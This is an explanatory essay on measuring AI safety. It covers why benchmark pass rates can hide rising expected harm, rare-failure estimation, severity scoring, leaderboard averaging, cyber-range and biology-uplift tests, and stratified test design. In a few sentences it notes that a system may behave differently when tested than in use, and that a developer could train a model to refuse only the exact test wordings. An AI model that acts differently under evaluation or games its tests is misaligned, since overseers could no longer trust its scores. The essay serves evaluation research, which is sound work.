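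In July 2026, NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on data kept in a sequestered environment. Organisations can submit original datasets that nobody else can access, and developers can submit models. The first tasks test models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Since a government institute runs the tests, developers don't have to send their models to a competitor or a commercial evaluator. But participation is voluntary, so a developer with a weak or heavily optimised model can choose not to take part. Sequestration also can't stop developers from picking the version that scores best if they may submit many versions and see every score.

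Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish what a benchmark measures and the evidence that it does so, but keep the questions, answer keys and scoring thresholds private. The College Board does this with the SAT, the American college admissions test, by publishing test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Truong and colleagues also recommend replacing private items regularly, because any item may eventually leak.

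Even when a test's design is public, outsiders can't find wrong answers in a private answer key. Most of the errors Epoch AI corrected in FrontierMath, for example, were in problems outsiders could not see. Independent reviewers with confidential access could look for such errors without releasing the questions, provided they don't also build or sell the models under test.

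## How hazard can change while a safety score stays the same

A typical safety benchmark sends a system a fixed set of risky prompts and reports the pass rate, which is the share of prompts that the system handled acceptably. Even if the prompts are sound and new to the system, the pass rate covers only part of what makes a system hazardous. Over a given period, the expected harm from a system's use is

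H = N × (u₁q₁s₁ + u₂q₂s₂ + … + uₖqₖsₖ)

Here N is the number of requests, and the sum runs over k kinds of case. For each kind, u is its share of all requests, q is the system's failure rate, and s is the average severity of the harm when the system fails. The pass rate on a test with weights w is

Pass rate = 1 − (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₖqₖ)

Only the failure rates appear in both formulas. The pass rate leaves out the volume of use and the severity of failures, and it replaces the frequency of each kind of case with a weight that the test's designers chose. Designers often make rare kinds far more common in the test than in use, so that there is something to measure. Any kind they leave out has a weight of zero, whatever its failure rate.

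Suppose a test contains only direct requests for dangerous help, and a company replaces version A of its system with version B:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 100 million | 200 million |
| Direct dangerous requests per day | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Failure rate on direct requests | 1% | 1% |
| Dangerous requests in long conversations per day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Failure rate in long conversations | 5% | 10% |
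| Average severity of a failure | 2 | 3 |
| Pass rate on the test | 99% | 99% |
| Expected harm per day | 300 | 1,200 |

Expected harm quadruples while the pass rate stays at 99%. Greater use and more severe failures would together have tripled it, and the higher failure rate in long conversations accounts for the rest. Hazard can also fall without changing the pass rate. For example, if the company offered the system only to vetted customers, there would be fewer dangerous requests.

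Few evaluators can fill in every term of the formula for a real system, because severity has no agreed unit and usually only the developer knows how many requests of each kind people make. The formula is still useful for checking which terms a piece of evidence covers.

### Failures too rare for the test

Suppose the failure rate on one kind of request rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. With 10 million such requests a day, the number of failures rises from 100 to 1,000. If an evaluator runs n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is

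P(no failures) = (1 − q)ⁿ

On a test with 1,000 prompts, the system's chance of a perfect score is 99% before the change and 90% after it. It will probably get one both times, even though expected harm has risen tenfold.

Such low rates matter because these systems handle so many messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure affecting one message in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

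A perfect score does put an upper limit on the failure rate. Setting the formula above equal to 5% and solving for q gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system passes all 1,000 prompts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to public safety benchmarks, including StrongREJECT (313 harmful requests) and AdvBench (520). The largest suite it reviews has 2,100. The table gives results for tests of these sizes and for a much larger one.

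| Trials | Upper limit if none fail | Chance of a perfect score if 1 in 1,000 fail | Chance of a perfect score if 1 in 10,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.95% | 73% | 97% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% | 81% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically 0% | 5% |

An evaluator would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass that test 74% of the time. A test of this size could therefore usually distinguish the two versions in the earlier example, but a test of 1,000 prompts usually could not.

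*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a sample contains no harmful answers, the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero on the rate of harmful answers. A model with a perfect score on 1,000 tests could have a true rate of 1 in 400 or 1 in a billion.

The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases that matter. StrongREJECT's prompts are not a random sample of real requests, so even a perfect score gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for similar prompts. If an evaluator runs one prompt 30,000 times, the limit applies only to that prompt.

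### Asking the same question thousands of times

Many safety tests take one answer per prompt, although a language model's answers vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 answers to each prompt from the model Llama 3.1 8B, using different random seeds and temperatures. The verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three answers matched it 95% of the time. But the majority verdict is a poor standard for rare failures, because it counts a prompt as safe even if 9 of its 20 answers are harmful.

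In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for much rarer failures. They gave the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five open models, first taking each model's most likely answer and then sampling 10,000 answers to each request. A judge model (a language model that scores other systems' answers) decided which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
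|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 are within 0.6 percentage points of each other on one try, but up to 47 points apart after 10,000 tries.

The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 at random, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a model that never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge models make errors. The lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that the judge's error rate was well below 1 in 10,000 on those models' answers, but it may have been higher on the other models' answers.

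Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events:

1. Make a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often.
2. Sample k answers from the copy and have the judge label each one as harmful (h = 1) or harmless (h = 0).
3. For each answer x, divide the probability that the original model would give it by the probability that the copy would.
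4. Average these ratios, counting harmless answers as zero.

Estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_original(x) / P_copy(x)

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001, so the estimated rate of harmful answers for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an evaluator who sampled 500 answers from the original would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

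The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples had produced no harmful answer, so it did not test the method on the rarest failures. Some of the published estimates are far below the rates that 10,000 samples could detect, including one of 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have.

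The same study shows that one fixed prompt reveals little about how a model handles a kind of request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. Failure rates often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate was about 1 in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference somewhat, but hardly by a factor of 100,000. A developer who trained a model to refuse the exact wording of a test could therefore leave the failure rate in ordinary use almost unchanged.

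### Following the risky answers, and extrapolating from the worst

Liu and colleagues take all their samples from the original model. They generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals and sort the unfinished answers into groups by how likely they seem to end in harm. They then copy some answers in the riskier groups and drop some in the safer ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

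For example, suppose an evaluator has 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and 2 of them look risky. If the evaluator gives 50 places to the risky group and 50 to the rest, the 50 answers in the risky group share a weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If 5 of these end in harm and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the evaluator sorts the answers, though poor sorting makes the method less efficient. A single run can still be far off, because the estimate may be zero in most runs and too high in a few. If the evaluator later changes the definition of harm, they can reuse the same samples for a new estimate, whereas a modified copy built for the old definition may produce few answers that count as harmful under the new one. The version that Liu and colleagues recommend also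 uses the model's internal state to sort the answers, so it needs the same privileged access.

These methods estimate the failure rate for one query at a time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) contrasts direct estimates of this sort with forecasting, the approach of Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their aim is to predict the worst query in a large deployment from the worst queries in a small test. They estimate the probability p that each query produces the dangerous behaviour and convert it to a score:

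ψ = −log(−log p)

They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare a score that high is, fit a straight line to the points, and extend the line. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that the points will fall approximately on a straight line for many distributions.

Let p be the chance that an answer to a given query is a failure. Suppose p is 1 in a million for the worst of 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −log p for the worst query has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, p will be about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures.

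Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

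Most of the experiments used the probability of one specific sentence or keyword instead of the probability of any dangerous answer, because it takes much less computation. The forecasts also depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same source. If real users ask in ways that the test doesn't include, the line may not apply to them. A tenfold error would also be as large as the change in failure rate in the earlier example. The method can therefore warn developers about failures they have not yet seen, but it may not reliably show that a new version fails ten times as often as the last.

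### When only a few failures are left to score

Severity is harder to estimate when a system refuses more often, because a refusal provides no harmful answer to score. Suppose a safety test has 500 dangerous prompts, and refusals rise from 90% to 99% between two versions of a system. The number of harmful answers to score falls from 50 to 5, a loss called sample depletion. If severity scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the standard error of the average rises from 2.8 to 8.9 points.

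The five remaining answers are also unlikely to be typical of the original 50. Suppose 45 of the 50 had a severity of 20 and the other 5 had a severity of 80, for an average of 26. If the new version refuses only the 45 milder cases, average severity rises to 80, even though no answer has become worse and expected harm per prompt has fallen from 2.6 to 0.8. A reader who saw only the average severity would think the system had become more dangerous.

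Measuring severity on a separate set of items reduces the problem. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 commercial models, studying their potential for chemical and biological misuse. It measured defence, or how well each model kept to its restrictions, in 298 five-round conversations in which another model applied increasing pressure. It measured severity on 200 separate technical questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The models answered between 77% and 100% of these questions, so each gave at least 154 answers to score, however well it had kept to its restrictions in the conversations.

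Jin and colleagues define expected harm as the share of these questions that the model answered times the average severity of the answers. This corresponds to q × s in the formula for H and leaves out the volume of use and the frequency of dangerous requests.

| Model | Defence (0–100) | Questions answered | Severity (0–100) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.6 | 77.0% | 75.7 | 58.3 |
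| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.6 | 82.0% | 78.0 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.3 | 89.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65.3 | 100% | 69.6 | 69.6 |

The two Claude models tie on defence but differ by 5.7 points in expected harm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-3.5-Turbo have almost the same expected harm because DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld more answers, but the answers it gave were more severe.

Empty replies make the Claude comparison less clear. In the defence test, about 78% of both models' turns came back empty, probably because a filter outside the model had blocked them, and Jin and colleagues gave empty replies nearly full marks. On the severity questions, Opus 4.5 withheld 23% of its answers, but only 3.5% were refusals in words. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18% and 1%. If the missing answers would have been as severe as the rest, expected harm rises to 73.0 for Opus 4.5 and 77.2 for Opus 4.8.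 The gap shrinks slightly, and the GPT-5 models in the study, which mostly refuse in words, have the lowest expected harm. A provider could also switch such a filter off for some customers, which would change the hazard without changing the model.

Small differences in severity are also uncertain because the main judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored harmful answers differently from three human experts. Its scores were 18.4 points higher on average, and its ranking of the answers agreed only moderately with theirs (a correlation of 0.63). Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

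The broader finding, that better defence did not make the remaining answers less harmful, depends less on small gaps. Between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5.5, the defence score rose from 65.3 to 96.3, while severity went from 69.6 to 72.8. Using separate items doesn't remove all selection, however, because the severity score still covers only the questions a model answered. It also shifts the measurement to milder questions, and answers to the most dangerous requests may differ more between models.

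### Two kinds of safety in one average

A leaderboard can also hide expected harm by averaging tests of different behaviours. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared 24 models' results on a static safety leaderboard with their results on newly generated prompts. The static score averaged nine tests. Seven measured whether a model refused harmful requests, and two measured whether a classifier flagged harmful language in the model's output.

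The static average was almost uncorrelated with the ranking on new harmful prompts (Kendall's τ = −0.016). When the average included only the seven refusal tests, τ was 0.670. The moderation scores were negatively correlated with that ranking, so adding them cancelled the agreement.

Deniz and colleagues say that the same problem affects a second leaderboard, HELM Safety, but their evidence is weaker. For the ten models on both leaderboards, HELM's full average agreed with the new ranking slightly better than its refusal tests did, at 0.600 against 0.511. One HELM test, of unnecessary refusals, did run in the opposite direction, but it did not ruin the overall ranking. Whether mixing tests hides a difference therefore depends on which tests and models a leaderboard includes.

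New prompts also revealed a larger safety gap between two sizes of Google's Gemma-3 model. The version with 1 billion parameters handled 93.8% of the new prompts safely, while the version with 27 billion handled 85.5%, a gap of 8.3 points. On the static leaderboard, the two scored 93.3% and 92.2%, only 1.1 points apart. A team that replaced the small model with the large one could therefore have lost much more safety than the static scores suggested. The result does not show that Gemma became less safe over time, because both models belong to the same generation.

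The main objection is that Deniz and colleagues chose the new prompts partly for their difficulty and for how strongly models disagreed on them. Such a set exaggerates differences, and a model that fails 14.5% of these prompts might fail far fewer in real use. Gemma-3 was not among the models used to choose the prompts, so its own failures did not influence the selection.

When prompts were picked at random from the candidate pool, about 85% of model pairs still differed by more than one point, compared with 94% for the selected set. Final selection therefore explains only part of the spread. But the candidates were not a neutral sample either, because they had been generated to divide a smaller group of models.

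The average hides even more in their privacy tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini withheld 52.5% of the private details overall, but it withheld all of them in one type of task and only 6.6% in another. The overall figure is far too optimistic for a company that uses the model only for the second type.

### What a dangerous-capability test can rule out

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a system could help someone do serious harm, such as by breaking into a computer network. A low score can be strong evidence of safety. If a harmful project requires a skill, and a system fails even easy tests of that skill with good prompting and tools, it is unlikely to be much help with the project. This argument works only if the test items are easier than the real task, and it can still fail because a system may behave differently when tested than in use.

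A saturated test can't show whether a system is just above the test's level or far beyond it, because items that a system always solves carry almost no information. In a small cybersecurity study, Jin and colleagues gave 75 multiple-choice questions to three older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo from 2023. All three scored above 98%, though their defence scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2. A more capable model could hardly have scored higher on the questions, even if it could do much more on a real network.

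Adding longer tasks to a saturated benchmark lets it measure some further improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. That change raises the estimated yearly growth in task length from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they marked the start of a faster one.

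AISI also tests models in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a company network, and another, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones" from start to finish. AISI says that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

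In a later round of testing, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These results show that both models can sometimes finish the attack, but ten attempts each are too few to rank them. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate on The Last Ones runs from about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and from 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5.

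A model that succeeds on a cyber range may still fail against a defended company. In the Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that existing tests measure only basic capabilities and are far from showing whether a system can do something dangerous in a real environment. He says that his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that new tests should measure how much effort or money an attack takes. Armadin sells this kind of testing, so it benefits if customers distrust public benchmarks. But cost does affect hazard, because more people can afford to use a model that completes the same attack for a hundredth of the price.

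Axios reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. It will focus on how severe the consequences of a successful jailbreak are, rather than only on whether one is possible.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

A high score can also overstate a hazard. By 2025, leading language models had outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. This raised the concern that the models could help untrained people acquire dangerous skills, but answering questions about an experiment is different from helping a beginner carry it out.

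Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in a physical laboratory to test whether access to language models improved novices' performance. They registered their plans in advance and had the results judged independently. It was the largest public trial of its kind. On the main outcome, which they had chosen in advance, novices with access to models did not do significantly better than those without it.

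The trial is better evidence about novices than a multiple-choice score because it includes the steps where people misunderstand advice, ask the wrong question or handle materials badly. In the formula, the severity of a correct answer is limited by what somebody can do with it. The trial weakens any argument that infers a large increase in what novices can do from expert-level test scores alone.

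It does not show that the models were no help. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety researchers should not treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. They recommend equivalence testing instead. The researchers first decide how large an effect would matter, and then test whether the data rule out an effect of that size. Vaccaro and colleagues express the effect as an uplift ratio:

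U = success with the model / success without it

Here "without it" means with ordinary tools such as web search, so the ratio measures what the model adds. They suggest that a study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give U = 5 as an example.

The choice of that threshold matters a lot. If 5% of people succeed without a model, a trial with 100 people in each group would detect a rise to 25% with the model about 98% of the time, but it would miss a rise to 10% about three times in four. A non-significant result would therefore be good evidence against a fivefold increase but poor evidence against a doubling.

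The ratio U can also mislead on its own, because expected harm depends on how many successes are added. U is 5 both when the success rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% and when it rises from 10% to 50%, but the first increase adds 4 successes per 1,000 people who try, and the second adds 400.

The trial also tested only novices using models from mid-2025. Experts may benefit more or less than novices, and later models may explain a procedure better even if they score no higher on a saturated biology test. Because large trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and the results of earlier trials. This works only if the benchmarks can still measure improvement. If a new model and its predecessor both score 98%, the forecast will be the same for both, even if the new one helps more in the laboratory.

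## Stratified item sets

A stratified item set keeps groups of items apart from the start, so that a reader can see a gain in one group and a loss in another even when they cancel in the total. Evaluators build and read such a set in four steps:

1. Choose the strata before seeing any results.
2. Fix the number of items in each stratum.
3. Report the success rate and its standard error for every stratum.
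4. Combine the strata with weights that match a stated population of cases, such as the requests one company received last month.

The strata should be chosen before seeing the results, because anyone who tries enough groupings afterwards will find one in which the new version looks worse. Fixing the number of tasks in each stratum keeps an unlucky draw from distorting the mix. If an evaluator instead picks 100 tasks at random from the earlier test of 900 short and 100 long tasks, the sample will usually contain 5 to 15 long ones.

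For strata with population shares u₁ to uₖ, observed success rates p₁ to pₖ and item counts n₁ to nₖ, the combined score and its standard error are

Score = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₖpₖ

SE = √(u₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + … + uₖ²pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ)

The weights don't have to match the item counts. An evaluator can include many items of a rare kind to measure it well and then give that kind a small weight in the total.

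### Dividing the items among the strata

There are three common rules:

- Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of the population.
- Equal allocation gives every stratum the same number of items.
- Variance-based allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes the number of items proportional to u√(p(1 − p)). Large strata get more items, and so do strata where results vary a lot.

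For a given number of items, Neyman's rule gives the combined score the smallest standard error. The table applies all three rules to the earlier example, in which version B gained 36 points on long tasks and lost 4 on short ones. The middle columns show the standard error of version A's score in percentage points, and the last two show each change divided by its standard error, assuming the two versions' results are independent.

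| Items | Short / long | SE, 10% of use is long tasks | SE, 50% of use is long tasks | Gain on long tasks | Loss on short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 900 / 100 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Proportional subset | 90 / 10 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance-based subset | 85 / 15 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Equal subset | 50 / 50 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.6 |

Evaluators commonly treat a difference of about two standard errors as real. By that standard, the full test detects both changes when its scores are split by stratum, although the total stays at 85%. A random subset of 100 tasks usually resembles the proportional subset, so it misses both changes. The equal subset detects the gain on long tasks but misses the loss on short ones.

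Reweighting doesn't make up for having too few items of the kind that matters. For a user who spends half their time on long tasks, success rises by 16 points. That rise is 2.8 standard errors on the equal subset but only 1.5 on the proportional subset.

How many items a stratum needs depends mostly on how small a change the evaluator wants to find. For an 80% chance of detection, each version must attempt about

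n ≈ 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_B − p_A)²

items in the stratum. The gain on long tasks needs about 26 items, and the loss on short tasks about 1,030.

Comparing the versions item by item can reduce that number. The standard error for paired results is √(churn / N). The loss on the 900 short tasks is therefore 6 standard errors if version B failed 36 extra tasks and passed no new ones, but only 2.4 if the two versions failed entirely different tasks.

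Neyman's rule can make hidden changes harder to detect because it assigns fewer items to strata where a system nearly always gets the same result. If a system passes 99% of the items in one safety stratum and 50% in another of equal weight, the rule gives the second about five times as many items. Yet a fall from 99% may be the change the evaluator needs to notice. Setting a minimum number of items per stratum keeps such strata from getting too few, but makes the total slightly less precise.

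### What clever allocation gains, and how it fails

The improvement in the combined score is usually modest. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimated a model's score on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned version of MMLU with 3,000 questions, from between 50 and 800 labelled answers. They had a smaller model answer every question ten times and sorted the questions into five strata by how much those answers disagreed. Compared with simple random sampling, the average squared error was:

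- 91.4% with proportional allocation
- 90.9% with equal allocation
- 83.7% with variance-based allocation, using the small model to estimate the spread
- 82.8% with variance-based allocation, using the true spread, which an evaluator would not know in practice

Five strata did better than two (88.5%) and slightly better than eight (85.5%). The researchers simulated 3,000 draws per budget, which leaves a random error of one or two points in each average, so the smallest differences may be chance. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision, which helps when an expert has to check each answer.

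Without a helper model, the evaluator has to estimate the spread in each stratum from a small pilot, which can be misleading. If the pilot has three items per stratum, a system with a 90% success rate in one stratum will solve all three of its items 73% of the time, making the estimated spread zero. A rule that uses this estimate without adjustment gives the stratum no more items.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) found in *TS-Neyman* that such rules could increase the squared error by more than a factor of ten. Their method keeps a range of plausible spreads for each stratum. Before each new item, it draws one value at random from every range and picks the stratum where another item would reduce the error most if those values were correct. On real data from CivilComments, a set of online comments, its squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation and within about 8% of the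 optimum. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can make Neyman's rule less efficient than a balanced split. An evaluator with no good estimate of the spreads therefore loses little accuracy by choosing equal allocation.

The best split also depends on cost. Morikawa and colleagues note that the optimal number of items in a stratum is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per item. When half of real use is in long tasks, Neyman's rule would give version A 38 short tasks and 62 long ones. If a long task cost 16 times as much to run as a short one, the best ratio would be about 71 short tasks to 29 long ones.

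### Strata by difficulty and strata by use

Dividing items by difficulty shows where on the ability scale a system changed and whether the test can still detect improvement. If the system scores 99% on easy items and rises from 20% to 35% on hard ones, these scores do not show which users will benefit. Dividing items by use, such as tax questions or medical advice, shows who will notice a change. But a use stratum of mostly easy items can saturate, just as a whole test can.

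Grouping items only by difficulty or only by kind of use can also hide changes that the other grouping would show. If a new version improves in economics and gets worse in physics, as happened with one of the model pairs in the churn study, its score on a difficulty stratum that mixes the two subjects may not change. An evaluator can group items by both difficulty and use, but the test then needs many more items. Five levels of difficulty and eight kinds of use make 40 cells, so a test with 50 items in each needs 2,000 items.

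Question writers do not label difficulty reliably. NIST estimated the difficulty of each GPQA-Diamond question from the answers of 22 models. The median difficulty was about the same for questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level. Subject mattered more, with chemistry harder than physics or biology. Either models and people find different questions hard, or the writers' labels are wrong even for people.

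Difficulty labels based on models' results have a different weakness. If an evaluator labels items hard because the old version failed them, the new version will do better on some of them by chance alone. Evaluators can avoid this by basing the labels on other models' results or on a separate set of attempts.

### Where the weights come from

The best source for weights is data on how often people submit each kind of prompt, such as usage logs. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "exposure reweighting" for weighting based on such data.

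In the model, equal weights can also make a system look more accurate than it is for users. A system's knowledge has gaps of different widths, and its errors are larger in the wide ones. A benchmark that tests each gap once gives them equal weight, but users' tasks fall in wide gaps more often because those gaps cover more of the possible tasks. In the baseline case, where the gaps follow a Poisson pattern, the average error variance for users is twice the benchmark's figure. Real benchmarks don't sample gaps this neatly, so the factor of two is an illustration rather than a correction to apply. For tests without usage data, the paper suggests reporting how much error rates vary between domains.

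Evaluators can also use weights to correct for items lost from a set. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test prompts in different writing styles, but some prompts produced no usable rewrite, which could leave too many easy questions in the new set. The paper grouped the original prompts by difficulty, based on the average success of all the models in the study, then weighted each group by its share of the original set, a method called post-stratification.

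### Items from real traffic

AI companies can take the items themselves from real use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company replaced its standard test of whether models produce forbidden content because recent models scored almost perfectly and the test no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes in safety. The new set, called Production Benchmarks, contains harder conversations based on real use of OpenAI's products. The conversations cover multiple languages, and most have several rounds of messages.

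OpenAI reported the results by category. One of the new models, gpt-5-main, did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with violent and non-violent crimes, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexually exploitative outputs and found that they broke the rules but were of low severity. A single average could have hidden both declines, and the category scores alone would not have shown how serious these outputs were.

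These sets come from real traffic but don't match its mix of cases. OpenAI explains in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that it built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". This selection can also favour newer models. Even two equally safe models fail on different prompts, and this set contains more of the prompts that the older one fails on. OpenAI was still using items of this kind in September 2026, when it reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from production and from people trying to break the model. That result applies to hard cases and doesn't show how often Astra fails in ordinary use.

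*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI developed to estimate those rates. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, deletes the old model's last reply from each, and has the new model write another. Automated graders then count the bad replies. Since the conversations are a sample of real use, each kind of request automatically has roughly the right weight.

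OpenAI applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations and compared the predicted rates with the rates it later observed in real traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were around a factor of 10. For behaviours whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction and size of the change better than the challenging prompts did.

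The simulation was less useful for small changes. According to the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), where rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation beat the challenging prompts in only two of five categories and the assumption that the old rate would continue in only three of nine. This is expected when a method's typical error is as large as the change.

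The paper separates two sources of forecast error: differences between the simulated environment and the real product, such as a web search returning something new, and changes in users' requests after a release. Differences in the environment caused the larger error. The two errors can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation was faithful.

Proportional sampling also gives rare requests very few items. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, so it recommends targeted tests for rare, severe failures. A targeted set can serve as a stratum, measuring the failure rate within a rare kind of request, and usage data can show how common that kind is.

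Outsiders have no access to this traffic. When OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The predictions were still often within a factor of three of the real rates, accurate enough for an outside auditor to notice a tenfold increase but not a doubling.

### Borrowing strength for small strata

A stratum with 20 items has a standard error of about 11 percentage points at a success rate of 50%. Evaluators can reduce this error with a multilevel model, which treats the strata as related and uses the results from each to help estimate the others. The generalized linear mixed models of Keller and colleagues are an example. When the model fits, it gives narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

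In simplified form, the model moves each stratum's result towards the average of all strata:

Estimate = λ × own result + (1 − λ) × average of all strata

λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the stratum's own result, and τ is how much the strata truly differ. A small stratum has a large s, so its estimate depends more on the other strata. This adjustment, called shrinkage, protects against the extreme results that small samples often produce.

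It can also understate a real change in one stratum. Suppose a test has ten strata of 20 items, and a new version scores 30 points lower in one stratum and the same in the rest. The average change is −3 points, and the standard error of each stratum's change is about 13. If the evaluator sets τ at 10 points, which is close to the true spread, λ is 0.37 and the estimated loss in the affected stratum is about 13 points. If the evaluator assumes that strata rarely differ and sets τ at 5, the estimated loss is about 6.5 points. With 200 items per stratum and the same τ of 5, the estimated loss would be about 19 points.

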